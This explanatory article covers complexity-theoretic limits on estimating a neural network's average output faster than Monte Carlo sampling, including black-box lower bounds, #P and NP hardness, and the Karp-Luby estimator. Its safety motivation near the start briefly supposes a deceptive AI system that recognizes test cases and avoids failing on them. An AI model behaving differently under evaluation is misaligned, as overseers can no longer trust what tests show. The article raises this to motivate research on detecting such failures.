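# Complexity-theoretic limits on estimating neural network behavior faster than Monte Carlo

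## What does it mean to beat Monte Carlo at estimating a network's average output?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and alternates between computing weighted sums and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum separately. Training sets the coefficients in these sums, which are called weights. After training, the network is a fixed formula that anyone who has the weights can evaluate on any input. Each evaluation is called a forward pass.

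Many questions about a network, such as how large its error is on average or how often it answers "yes", are questions about an expected value. For a network M and a probability distribution D over inputs, this is the mean of M(x) when x is drawn from D. If the output is always 0 or 1, the mean is the probability of a 1. The usual way to estimate the mean is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on independent random inputs and averages the outputs. Sampling uses the weights only to run the network. An algorithm that also inspects them has more information, so it might get a better estimate from the same amount of computation. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, helps identify when it cannot.

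Part of the interest comes from AI safety. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on keeping AI systems safe. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* pairs an AI model M with a catastrophe detector C, a second program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if acting on it would cause large-scale harm. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1. Since C can itself be a neural network, C and M together form one larger network, and the probability is its average output. In any model worth deploying, that probability is tiny, so billions of samples may contain no catastrophe whether the true rate is one in a trillion or zero. A capable system might also recognize obvious test cases and avoid failing on them, which AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, gives as a reason to look at the weights. ARC hopes that a deceptive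 system would still fail at some very low rate, and that a sensitive enough estimate would distinguish it from a harmless one. ARC does not yet know how to build a reliable detector and treats that as a separate problem.

### What sampling costs

Write μ for the true average and σ² for the variance of the output on a single random input. The mean of N independent outputs is correct on average, and its variance is σ²/N, because the variances of independent quantities add and the division by N enters squared. The typical error is therefore σ/√N. Measured in units of σ, an error of ε takes

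N = 1/ε²

forward passes. An error of 0.01 costs 10,000 passes, and an error of 0.001 costs a million.

Sampling is hard to beat mainly because this formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A network that reads 300 bits has more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms, but 10,000 random inputs still give its average to within about a hundredth of σ.

The amount of computation in one forward pass depends on the architecture. The standard test case is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a network of fully connected layers with a simple nonlinearity between them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers an MLP with L hidden layers, each n neurons wide, and Gaussian inputs. A pass multiplies a vector by L + 1 matrices of size n × n, which takes n² multiplications per matrix. With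 the depth held fixed, sampling to tolerance ε takes time of order n²/ε². For width 256 and four hidden layers, a pass takes 327,680 multiplications, and an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 passes, or 3.3 billion multiplications. The contest described in the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* uses the same setup and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms.

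Beating Monte Carlo means reaching the same mean squared error in fewer operations. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so only gains that grow with n or 1/ε count there. Other gains can still be useful. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points that cover the input space more evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10 when Wu and colleagues tried it on random networks of width 256. Their weight-based methods achieved much larger gains on most of the same networks.

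Sampling does worst on rare events. Suppose the output is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance is then close to p, so the mean squared error of N samples is about p/N. Always answering zero, without running the network, gives a squared error of p². As Wu and colleagues point out, this is lower than the sampling error when p is below 1/N. Estimating p to within 10 percent takes about 100/p samples, which is a hundred million passes for a one-in-a-million event.

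Knowledge of the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a toy example. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling the whole system would take roughly 10¹⁸ passes to find one. Sampling each condition separately and multiplying the estimated probabilities gives a rough estimate in about three million passes. This works only because the conditions are independent, which someone has to learn by looking inside the system.

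### What counts as an estimate

Whether any algorithm can beat sampling depends on four parts of the problem statement: the kind of error allowed, the algorithm's access to the network, whether it can use randomness, and the set of networks it must handle.

**Exact, relative or additive error.** An exact answer equals the true average. Additive error is the absolute difference between the estimate and the truth, and relative error is that difference as a fraction of the truth. The two are similar when the average is near one half. But for the catastrophe, where the average is 10⁻¹⁸, an estimate of zero has an additive error of only 10⁻¹⁸ and a relative error of 100 percent, which makes it useless in relative terms. Sampling naturally controls additive error.

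A black-box estimator learns about the network only by running it on inputs. Plain sampling and quasi-Monte Carlo are both black-box methods. A weight-based estimator reads the weights and may also run the network. Limits on black-box estimators follow from how much a given number of runs can reveal. These limits don't apply to an algorithm that has the full description of the network, because that description determines the average in principle, and the only obstacle is computing it.

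An estimation algorithm can be randomized or deterministic. A randomized algorithm makes random choices, and its guarantee holds with high probability or on average over those choices. A deterministic algorithm always returns the same answer on the same input, so its guarantee makes no allowance for unlucky random choices.

**Worst case or average case.** A worst-case guarantee holds for every network of a given kind. An average-case guarantee holds on average over networks from a stated distribution, so it permits large errors on a few of them. Sampling has a worst-case guarantee, since the derivation above used nothing about M except its variance. The theorems of Wu and colleagues are average-case. Their algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's mean output over random inputs. They then measure the algorithm's accuracy by averaging its squared error over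 random choices of the weights.

An estimator can also be deterministic, faster or mechanistic, and these are different properties. "Mechanistic" is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) informal term for an estimator that deduces the average from the network's structure and never treats the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. ARC has no formal definition, but it illustrates the idea with a network that reads n bits. The estimator starts with an uninformative explanation of the network, which suggests an average of 0, then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has verified only those hundred inputs and has no structural reason to extend the pattern to the others. If the network outputs 1 on every input, the mechanistic estimate will be far too low until the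 estimator is given an explanation of why.

None of the three properties implies the others. Running the network on all 2ⁿ inputs is deterministic and arguably mechanistic, since it checks every input, but it is far too slow. One can also make sampling deterministic by replacing the random inputs with a fixed pseudorandom list. Vadhan's *Pseudorandomness* surveys the theory of such objects, which "look random" although their construction uses little or no randomness. Averaging over such a list still infers the network's behavior on unseen inputs from its behavior on seen ones, so it is not mechanistic, and nothing about it makes it faster. By contrast, the calculation with three independent conditions draws random samples, so it is not deterministic, but it is faster than plain sampling by a factor of hundreds of billions. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimators can always at least match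 sampling if they have a short explanation of the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

### How a network can contain a circuit

Most of what complexity theorists know about estimating averages concerns Boolean circuits rather than neural networks. A Boolean circuit takes bits as input and combines them through gates such as AND, OR and NOT until one output bit remains. The circuit's acceptance probability is the fraction of inputs on which that bit is 1. Results about circuits apply to networks because a network can simulate any circuit, gate by gate.

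The most common nonlinearity in networks of this kind is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. For x and y equal to 0 or 1,

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1).

The quantity x + y − 1 equals −1, 0, 0 and 1 on the four possible inputs, and ReLU leaves 0, 0, 0 and 1. Negation needs no neuron of its own: NOT x = 1 − x is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the next layer can absorb it into its own weights and constants. OR follows by combination, since "x or y" is the negation of "neither x nor y":

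OR(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the three-input version of this OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), to turn logical formulas into networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) presents the same translation for students.

Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" as an example. The first clause fails only when x and y are both 0, and the second fails only when x = 1 and z = 0. Two hidden neurons detect the two failures, and the output neuron checks that neither has happened:

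- a = ReLU(1 − x − y)
- b = ReLU(x − z)
- output = ReLU(1 − a − b)

On the input (0, 1, 0), both a and b are 0 and the output is 1. On (1, 1, 0), the second failure occurs, so b = 1 and the output is 0. The output is 1 on exactly four of the eight inputs. The network's average output over uniformly random bits is therefore 1/2, and so is the circuit's acceptance probability.

Estimation is difficult because the parts of a circuit depend on each other, as even this small case shows. Each clause holds with probability 3/4. An estimator that treated the clauses as independent would multiply these probabilities to get 9/16, which is too high. The clauses share the variable x and can never fail together, because one fails only when x = 0 and the other only when x = 1. With three variables, this dependence is easy to trace by hand. In a circuit with thousands of gates, bits branch and recombine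 many times, and nobody knows a fast method that tracks every such dependence.

In larger circuits, a gate may use a bit from several layers earlier. A layered network passes values only from each layer to the next, so neurons in the layers between must copy the bit forward. One neuron can copy a 0 or 1, since ReLU(x) = x for those values. Sälzer and Lange use a pair of neurons to copy values that may be negative, since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). A circuit with n inputs, s gates and depth d thus becomes a network with at most about d(s + n) neurons, which is only modestly larger than the circuit.

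The remaining gap is that real networks usually accept any real number as input, while a circuit expects bits. Sälzer and Lange faced the same gap in studying whether any input at all leads a network to a given output. They added neurons that compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, a quantity that equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and required it to be zero. (A gadget in an earlier proof by other researchers had failed to exclude the values in between.) For averages over Gaussian inputs that device is no help, because a Gaussian number has no chance of being exactly 0 or 1. A steep ramp built from two ReLUs works instead:

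r(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1), with k large.

This function is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1/k, and stays at 1 after that. Half of all Gaussian inputs are negative, so r(x) behaves like a fair coin flip unless x lands on the ramp between 0 and 1/k, which happens with probability at most 0.4/k. With n inputs, the chance that any of them lands on a ramp is at most 0.4n/k. When one does, the gates above still produce values between 0 and 1, so the network's average output differs from the circuit's acceptance probability by at most 0.4n/k.

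Increasing k shrinks the discrepancy. The acceptance probability of a circuit with n inputs is a whole multiple of 1/2ⁿ. If k exceeds 0.8n · 2ⁿ, the discrepancy is less than half of 1/2ⁿ, so rounding the network's exact average to the nearest multiple recovers the exact number of accepted inputs. Such a k is huge, but writing it down takes only slightly more than n binary digits.

### The complexity classes

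Theorists sort problems into classes by the resources that solving them takes, and four classes matter for estimating averages.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Deciding whether a circuit accepts at least one input is such a problem, and the accepted input is the certificate. The problem is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it. Sälzer and Lange showed that the corresponding question about ReLU networks, whether some permitted input leads to an output in a specified range,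 is also NP-complete. It stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer. In deeper networks, it stays hard even when the weights and constants can take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to coin flips answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. It is the randomized counterpart of P. Repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote makes the chance of error negligible. Randomness may add no power, since P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. This is a theorem of Impagliazzo and Wigderson, which *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma* (Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2000) builds on. Estimating an average requires a numerical answer, and *Efficiently approximable real-valued functions* (Kabanets, Rackoff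 and Cook) extends BPP to cover this case. The extended class contains the functions that a randomized algorithm can approximate to within any additive error ε in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. Computing a circuit's acceptance probability is a complete problem for this class, so a fast deterministic algorithm for approximating that probability would yield fast deterministic approximations for every function in the class.

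#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that ask how many certificates exist, such as how many inputs a circuit accepts. Dividing that count by 2ⁿ gives the acceptance probability. The Alignment Research Center works through a formula with three clauses and five variables, which 20 of the 32 possible assignments satisfy, for a probability of 5/8. Treating its clauses as independent would give (7/8)³, or about 0.67.

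Translating circuits into networks connects these classes to the estimation problem. Suppose a fast algorithm could estimate the average output of every ReLU network to some standard of accuracy. One could then estimate any circuit's acceptance probability to the same standard by converting the circuit into a network and running the algorithm on it. The conversion adds some error, but a steeper ramp makes that error as small as one likes. So if no fast algorithm can estimate acceptance probabilities this accurately for all circuits, none can estimate average outputs this accurately for all networks. This argument covers only the worst case. It shows that networks built from hard circuits are hard to estimate, but not how often random initialization or training would produce networks that are equally hard.

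## How well can any estimator do if it only runs the network?

Plain sampling is the simplest black-box estimator. Other estimators might choose each input based on earlier outputs, or combine the outputs other than by averaging. For an arbitrary network, neither change reduces the number of runs needed by more than a constant factor. The proofs count only the runs, which theorists call queries, and allow unlimited computation between them, so the limit holds no matter how fast the computer is.

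### Telling two averages apart

*Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proves this for functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. The proof draws a function at random from one of two groups, those with mean exactly 1/2 + ε or those with mean exactly 1/2 − ε. An estimate with error below ε identifies the group, because it is above 1/2 for the first group and below 1/2 for the second. Estimating the mean this accurately therefore takes at least as many runs as identifying the group.

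Since the function is random, every untried input is equally likely to return 1, so it doesn't matter which one the estimator picks next. The estimator learns only how many of its N runs returned 1. That count averages N/2 + εN in one group and N/2 − εN in the other, with a standard deviation of about √N/2. For ε = 0.01, a hundred runs give about 51 or 49 ones, with a standard deviation of 5, so the two cases look almost the same. Ten thousand runs give about 5,100 or 4,900, with a standard deviation of 50, which separates them clearly. In general, the gap of 2εN exceeds the standard deviation only once N is of order 1/ε².

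The full theorem also takes account of δ, the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. Sampling needs at most ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. For an error of 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, that is about 73,000 runs, and the theorem puts the minimum for any black-box estimator at about 25,000. Goldreich, in *A Sample of Samplers*, conjectures that the lower bound can be raised. (A quantum computer could manage with about 1/ε runs, but the bound holds for every ordinary one.)

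### Why the inputs have to be random

Suppose a deterministic estimator runs a network on N of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 0 every time. The network might output 0 on every other input too, so that its mean is 0, or it might output 1 on all of them, so that its mean is 1 − N/2ⁿ. The estimator returns the same number in both cases, so its error in one of them is at least half of 1 − N/2ⁿ. Vadhan shows that to guarantee an error of at most 1/4, the estimator must therefore try at least half of all possible inputs, which is about 10⁹⁰ runs for a network with 300 input bits.

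Choosing inputs adaptively does not help a deterministic estimator. As long as every output is 0, the estimator always queries the same sequence of inputs, so an adversary can work out that sequence in advance and build the bad function to output 0 on all of them. An adversary cannot do this to a sampler that makes its random choices after the function is fixed.

The estimator can, however, work with few coin flips. With 300 input bits, an error of 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of failure, plain sampling uses about 18,400 independent inputs, which take 5.5 million flips. Goldreich describes a method that uses only 600 flips, to draw two random 300-bit strings, r and s. Its i-th input is r + aᵢs, where the aᵢ are fixed, distinct multipliers and the arithmetic is that of a finite field. Any two of these inputs are independent of each other, and the variance formula σ²/N requires nothing more.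 The method needs more runs than plain sampling, 50,000 instead of 18,400. Canetti and colleagues also proved a lower bound on coin flips, which implies that an estimator making 50,000 runs with this accuracy needs at least 287 flips.

### Rare events

Estimating a small probability p to within 10 percent takes about 100/p runs, or 10⁸ for a one-in-a-million event. N runs produce about pN occurrences of the event, give or take √(pN), so the relative error is about 1/√(pN), which is 10 percent when pN = 100.

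Setting N to 100/p requires already knowing p. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross solved this with a stopping rule that runs the network until the event has occurred a fixed number of times, then divides that number by the number of runs. The precision depends on the number of occurrences, so the same threshold works for every p. Huber (2013) gives the constants in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*. For an error of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, the threshold is 1,167 occurrences, or about 1.2 billion runs for a one-in-a-million event. No method with the same guarantee can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

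Later work narrowed the constant. Huber's own method reaches the same guarantee with 388 occurrences, and he proved that any method with this guarantee needs at least about 84/p runs on average. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) studied the root-mean-square relative error instead. They proved that, for small p and ε, a stopping rule of this type takes about 1/(ε²p) runs (again 100/p when ε = 0.1), and that no method that works for every p can do noticeably better.

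A sampler needs about 3/p runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event of probability p even once. For a catastrophe with a probability of one in a trillion, that is about three trillion runs. Goldreich shows that no black-box method reduces the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

Importance sampling is the usual way to make rare events easier to find. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each output to correct for the change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests of this on transformers with one to four layers. The rare event was that the model ranked one particular token highest, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 forward passes. Two versions of importance sampling beat both plain sampling and methods that modeled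 the network's internal activations. Hilton classes importance sampling as black-box but calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary, because both versions used gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Computing gradients directly requires the weights. An estimator that can only run the network has to find the event by trial, unless the outputs on ordinary inputs help locate it.

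### What smoothness buys

When inputs are real numbers, nearby inputs often give similar outputs, and a black-box estimator can exploit that. The standard model is a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose values and partial derivatives up to order k are at most 1 in absolute value. In 1959, Bakhvalov found how fast the best possible error shrinks with the number of runs. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) reviews the results. The last two columns apply them to k = 2, ignoring constant factors that depend on d.

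| Estimator | Error after N runs | One input | 300 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | N^(−1/2) | N^(−0.5) | N^(−0.5) |
| Best deterministic | N^(−k/d) | N^(−2) | N^(−0.007) |
| Best randomized | N^(−k/d − 1/2) | N^(−2.5) | N^(−0.507) |

With one input, ten times as many runs cut the error of the best randomized estimator by a factor of about 300, compared with about 3 for plain sampling. With 300 inputs and 10,000 runs, the extra factor N^(−k/d) is 0.94, an improvement of only 6 percent over plain sampling.

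The best randomized method uses half of its runs to build an approximation whose average it can compute exactly, and the other half to sample the difference between the function and the approximation. When the function has few inputs, the approximation is good and the difference varies little. With hundreds of inputs, any approximation built from a feasible number of runs is poor, and the difference varies about as much as the function itself.

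*Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) outlines why no deterministic method can do better. A function can be built from 2N small, non-overlapping bumps in the input space, each pointing up or down. N runs miss at least N of the bumps. The limit on the derivatives keeps the bumps low, and each contributes on the order of N^(−k/d − 1) to the average. If all the missed bumps point the same way, they shift the average by N times that amount, which is the deterministic rate. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and shift it by only √N times that amount, which is the randomized rate.

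The constants in these rates depend on d, so the rates alone do not determine how many runs are needed to reach a fixed error when d is large. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012) proved that for deterministic methods the number of runs grows faster than exponentially in d. Novak's explicit bound for k = 2 is about 10²⁶⁰ runs with 300 inputs and an error of 0.01, while plain sampling reaches the same typical error with 10,000 runs.

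Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs evenly, can escape this limit if the function is smooth in a stronger sense, with well-behaved mixed derivatives (derivatives taken with respect to several inputs in turn). For such functions, the best deterministic error is of order N^(−k) · (log N)^((d−1)/2), so the power of N no longer depends on d. But with 300 inputs and 10,000 runs, the logarithmic factor is about 10¹⁴⁴, so the formula guarantees nothing at that size. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition anyway. Even ReLU(x − y) fails it, because its slope jumps along the diagonal x = y. These theorems therefore do not explain the gains that Wu and colleagues measured for quasi-Monte Carlo on random networks.

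### The volume of a convex body

A guarantee of convexity helps an estimator more than a guarantee of smoothness. A body is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose an estimator can only test whether a given point lies in the body. A network that outputs 1 inside the body and 0 outside would be such a test, and its average over a surrounding box would be the share of the box that the body fills.

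Deterministic estimators fail here too, as Elekes showed in 1986. Suppose the body lies within a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the estimator tests N points of the ball and finds all of them in the body. The body could be the whole ball or only the convex hull of the tested points, the smallest convex body that contains them. This hull is covered by N smaller balls, one for each tested point, whose diameters run from the center of the large ball to the tested points. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most 1/2ᵈ of its volume. The hull therefore fills at most N/2ᵈ of the large ball. After a million tests in 300 dimensions, the body could still fill the whole ball or less than 10⁻⁸⁴ of it. Bárány and Füredi later strengthened the result by showing that after any polynomial number of tests, the volume remains uncertain by a factor that grows roughly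 like (d/log d)ᵈ.

Randomness makes the problem tractable. In 1989, Dyer, Frieze and Kannan gave an algorithm that, with high probability, estimates the volume to within any chosen relative error ε, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Sampling from a surrounding box would be too slow, because the body may fill almost none of it. Even a ball in 20 dimensions fills only one part in 40 million of the smallest box around it. Their algorithm starts with a small ball inside the body and enlarges it in steps, so that the volume of the part of the body it covers at most doubles each time. At each step, a random walk samples points from the larger part, and the fraction that land in the smaller part estimates the ratio of the two volumes. This ratio is at least one half, so the estimate doesn't depend on rare events. Dividing the volume of the starting ball by the product of the ratios gives the volume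 of the body.

Trevisan (2014), in *Notes for Lecture 10*, cites this problem as one where randomized black-box algorithms succeed and deterministic ones provably take exponential time. It also shows that a black-box estimator can beat plain sampling by an exponential factor, given a strong promise about the function. We have no such promise about the set of inputs on which a network misbehaves.

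### From arbitrary functions to networks

The lower bounds for functions on bits allow any function, including ones that no network of reasonable size could compute. The 1/ε² bound still holds when only moderately large networks are allowed. The proof uses a function that evaluates a polynomial of degree N − 1 with random coefficients over a finite field of 2ⁿ elements, and outputs 1 when the value, read as a whole number, is below (1/2 + ε) · 2ⁿ. The polynomial's values at any N inputs are independent, so the outputs from up to N runs have exactly the same distribution as flips of a biased coin. A circuit with on the order of N · n² gates can compute this function, and a ReLU network can simulate the circuit.

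The deterministic bound is less robust. The bad function in its proof is 0 on exactly the inputs that the estimator tries, and a circuit for it may have to list them all. If the estimator makes many more runs than the network has gates, the network may be too small to hold the list. Because of this gap, which Vadhan points out, one fixed list of inputs might still work for every network up to a given size.

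On large networks with no special promise, therefore, any gain over sampling beyond a constant factor has to come from reading the weights. In the polynomial network, for example, a black-box estimator needs about 1/ε² runs to detect the bias, but the threshold (1/2 + ε) · 2ⁿ is one of the network's constants, so an estimator that recognized the construction could read off the average without running the network. Vadhan notes that it is not even clear what would count as a query for an algorithm that has the full description of a circuit.

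## How hard is it to get the average exactly, or to within a percentage?

The limits on black-box methods don't apply to an estimator that reads the network's weights, but it still has to compute the average from them. In the worst case, computing the average exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Guaranteeing an estimate within a given percentage of the average is easier but still NP-hard, although it takes little compute for networks with some kinds of structure.

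### Exact averages

Take the formula

(a or b) and (b or c) and (c or d) and (d or a).

Setting all four variables to 1 satisfies it, so a satisfying assignment obviously exists. Counting the satisfying assignments takes more work. Theorists call this counting problem #SAT, and anyone who could compute a network's exact average could solve it. The gate construction from earlier turns the formula into a network with one hidden neuron per clause:

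- h₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b)
- h₂ = ReLU(1 − b − c)
- h₃ = ReLU(1 − c − d)
- h₄ = ReLU(1 − d − a)
- output = ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

When the inputs are bits, the network outputs 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Seven of the 16 assignments satisfy it: the one with no zeros, the four with a single zero, and the two in which only a and c, or only b and d, are 0. The average output over random bits is therefore 7/16, and multiplying it by 16 gives the number of satisfying assignments.

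The recipe works for any formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning a set of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a set of variables or their negations joined by "or". A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with m + 1 neurons, and the count equals 2ⁿ times the network's exact average. The steep ramps described earlier extend this to Gaussian inputs.

*The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) introduced the class #P and proved that computing the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries, is complete for it. *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (Valiant, 1979) added many more complete problems, including some where finding a single solution is easy. One of these is counting the satisfying assignments of formulas like the one above, with two variables per clause and no negations. A fast exact algorithm for networks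 as simple as this one would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem in NP.

It would also answer more complicated questions, such as whether a circuit is the smallest one that computes its function. The answer is yes if for every smaller circuit there is an input on which the two differ. Questions built from a fixed number of alternating "for every" and "there is" clauses make up the polynomial hierarchy, and NP is the level with a single "there is". Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a #P counter can answer every question in the hierarchy. *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives a short proof in two steps. First, a randomized algorithm reduces any such question to questions about whether a number of solutions is odd or even. Then a counter can replace both the randomness and the odd-or-even questions.

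Even a yes-or-no question about the average can be this hard. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible certificates are valid, such as whether a circuit accepts more than half of its inputs. *The Complexity of Counting II* (Beame, 2016) shows that an algorithm for such majority questions can recover exact counts by binary search. For example, we can test whether the formula above has more than five satisfying assignments by adding a fifth input e. The new circuit evaluates the formula when e = 0 and accepts a fixed list of 11 of the 16 assignments when e = 1. It accepts 7 + 11 = 18 of its 32 inputs, which is more than half, so the count exceeds five. To test for more than seven, we shorten the list to 9. The total is then exactly 16, which is not more than half, so the answer is no. With n variables, n + 1 such questions determine the count.

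These hard cases depend on tiny differences in the average. For a network with 300 input bits, accepting one more input changes the average by about 10⁻⁹⁰. Few people need a network's average that precisely. Sampling to an additive error of 0.01 still takes only 10,000 passes, and the #P-hardness of exact averages does not show that a weight-based estimator would need as much computation.

### Percentage error

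Relative error is more useful than an exact answer when the event is rare, and it is easier to achieve, but it is still NP-hard in general. When a CNF formula is converted into a network as above, the average output is exactly 0 if no assignment satisfies the formula and at least 1/2ⁿ otherwise. An estimate within 10 percent of the average must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it decides whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. The same argument works for a guarantee of 99 percent. A fast randomized estimator would imply that every problem in NP is in BPP, which most researchers also consider false.

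The problem remains NP-hard even if the probability is known to be above zero and the estimate may be wrong by a factor of 1,000. To show this, we add 20 new variables to the formula and accept an assignment if it satisfies the original formula or if all the variables, old and new, are 0. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, exactly one assignment passes. If it is satisfiable, at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 assignments pass, because the new variables can take any values. An estimate of this count that is correct to within a factor of 1,000 is at most 1,000 in the first case and at least 1,048 in the second, so we could use it to decide whether the original formula is satisfiable.

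Nothing similar follows for additive error, because an estimate of 0 can be accurate enough in both cases.

### Approximate counting with an NP oracle

Estimating a count to within a percentage, or relative error, would be easy if NP problems were easy to solve. Stockmeyer proved in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* (1983) that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step, can estimate any count in #P to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time.

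The method uses random hashing, which in its common modern form means adding random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint includes every variable with probability 1/2, and a coin flip decides whether the sum of the included variables must be even or odd. Any assignment passes with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. After each constraint, the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether any solution is left. A formula with 1,000 satisfying assignments has about 500 left after one constraint, 250 after two and one after ten. If the solutions run out at ten constraints, the estimate is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

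Randomness can shift the stopping point, but rarely by much. Any two different assignments pass the constraints independently, so the variance of the number of survivors is at most its mean. When the expected number of survivors is at least 16, the chance that none survive is at most 1/16. When the expected number is at most 1/16, the chance that any survive is also at most 1/16. The estimate is therefore within a factor of 32 of the truth with probability at least 7/8.

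To sharpen the estimate, the algorithm writes 100 copies of the formula, each with its own variables, and joins them with "and". If the original has N satisfying assignments, the combined formula has N¹⁰⁰. Estimating N¹⁰⁰ to within a factor of 32 and taking the hundredth root gives N to within a factor of 32^(1/100), an error of less than 4 percent.

This places approximate counting within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. By Toda's theorem, exact counting is at least as hard as every level. If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a count to within a chosen percentage, but nobody knows whether one could count exactly. Practical programs based on this method use a satisfiability solver as the oracle and can spend more than 99 percent of their running time in it. They work well when the solver does, and worst-case theory cannot predict when that will be.

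### Karp and Luby's estimator

For some formulas, approximate counting needs no oracle. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of patterns, each of which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others free. The formula is true if the input matches at least one pattern. Finding a satisfying input is therefore trivial, so the NP-hardness argument above does not apply. Counting the satisfying inputs exactly is still #P-complete, but in 1983 Karp and Luby gave a randomized algorithm that estimates the count to within any chosen relative error in polynomial time.

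As an example, suppose a detector reads a long string of random bits and fires if bits 1 to 20 are all 1, or bits 2 to 21, or bits 3 to 22. Each pattern has probability 1/2²⁰, and the three probabilities add up to 3/2²⁰. Because the patterns overlap, the true probability of firing is lower, exactly 2/2²⁰, or one in 524,288. Karp and Luby's estimator works as follows:

1. Choose a pattern at random, with chances proportional to the patterns' probabilities. Here each has a chance of 1/3.
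2. Set the bits in that pattern to 1 and flip a fair coin for every other bit.
3. Count how many of the patterns the resulting input contains. Call this number K and record 1/K.
4. Repeat, average the recorded values and multiply by the sum of the patterns' probabilities, here 3/2²⁰.

An input that contains K patterns can be drawn in K ways, one through each pattern, so the estimator records 1/K to correct for the overcounting. If it picks bits 1 to 20, K depends on bits 21 and 22. K is 1 when bit 21 is 0, 2 when only bit 21 is 1, and 3 when both are 1. The average of 1/K is then 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/12 = 17/24. Bits 3 to 22 give the same average by symmetry, and the middle pattern, bits 2 to 21, gives 14/24. The average over the three patterns is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3/2²⁰ gives the correct value, 2/2²⁰.

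The recorded values lie between 1/3 and 1, so they vary little, and about 1,900 samples are enough for a typical relative error of 1 percent. Plain sampling needs about 5.2 billion samples for the same accuracy. With 1,900 plain samples, the chance that the detector fires even once is less than half a percent.

One can work out the overlaps among three patterns by hand, but m patterns have up to 2ᵐ combinations of overlaps, which the estimator avoids listing. The lecture notes *DNF Counting and Unreliability* show that the true probability is always at least 1/m of the sum of the patterns' probabilities. About m/ε² samples are therefore enough for a relative error of ε, however rare the event. For a thousand patterns and an error of 1 percent, that is at most ten million samples, whether the probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers are still improving the method for probabilistic databases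 and network reliability, most recently in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026).

The estimator reads the formula to decide where to sample, so the black-box lower bound of about 1/(ε²p) runs does not apply. Reading structure in this way can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate rare events, although the estimator still samples random inputs and has random error.

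The method needs the probability of each pattern, a way to draw random inputs that contain it, and a quick test for whether an input contains it. If we had these for a list of patterns covering every way a network could fail, the same estimator would give the overall failure probability. The hard part would be finding that list and showing that it is complete.

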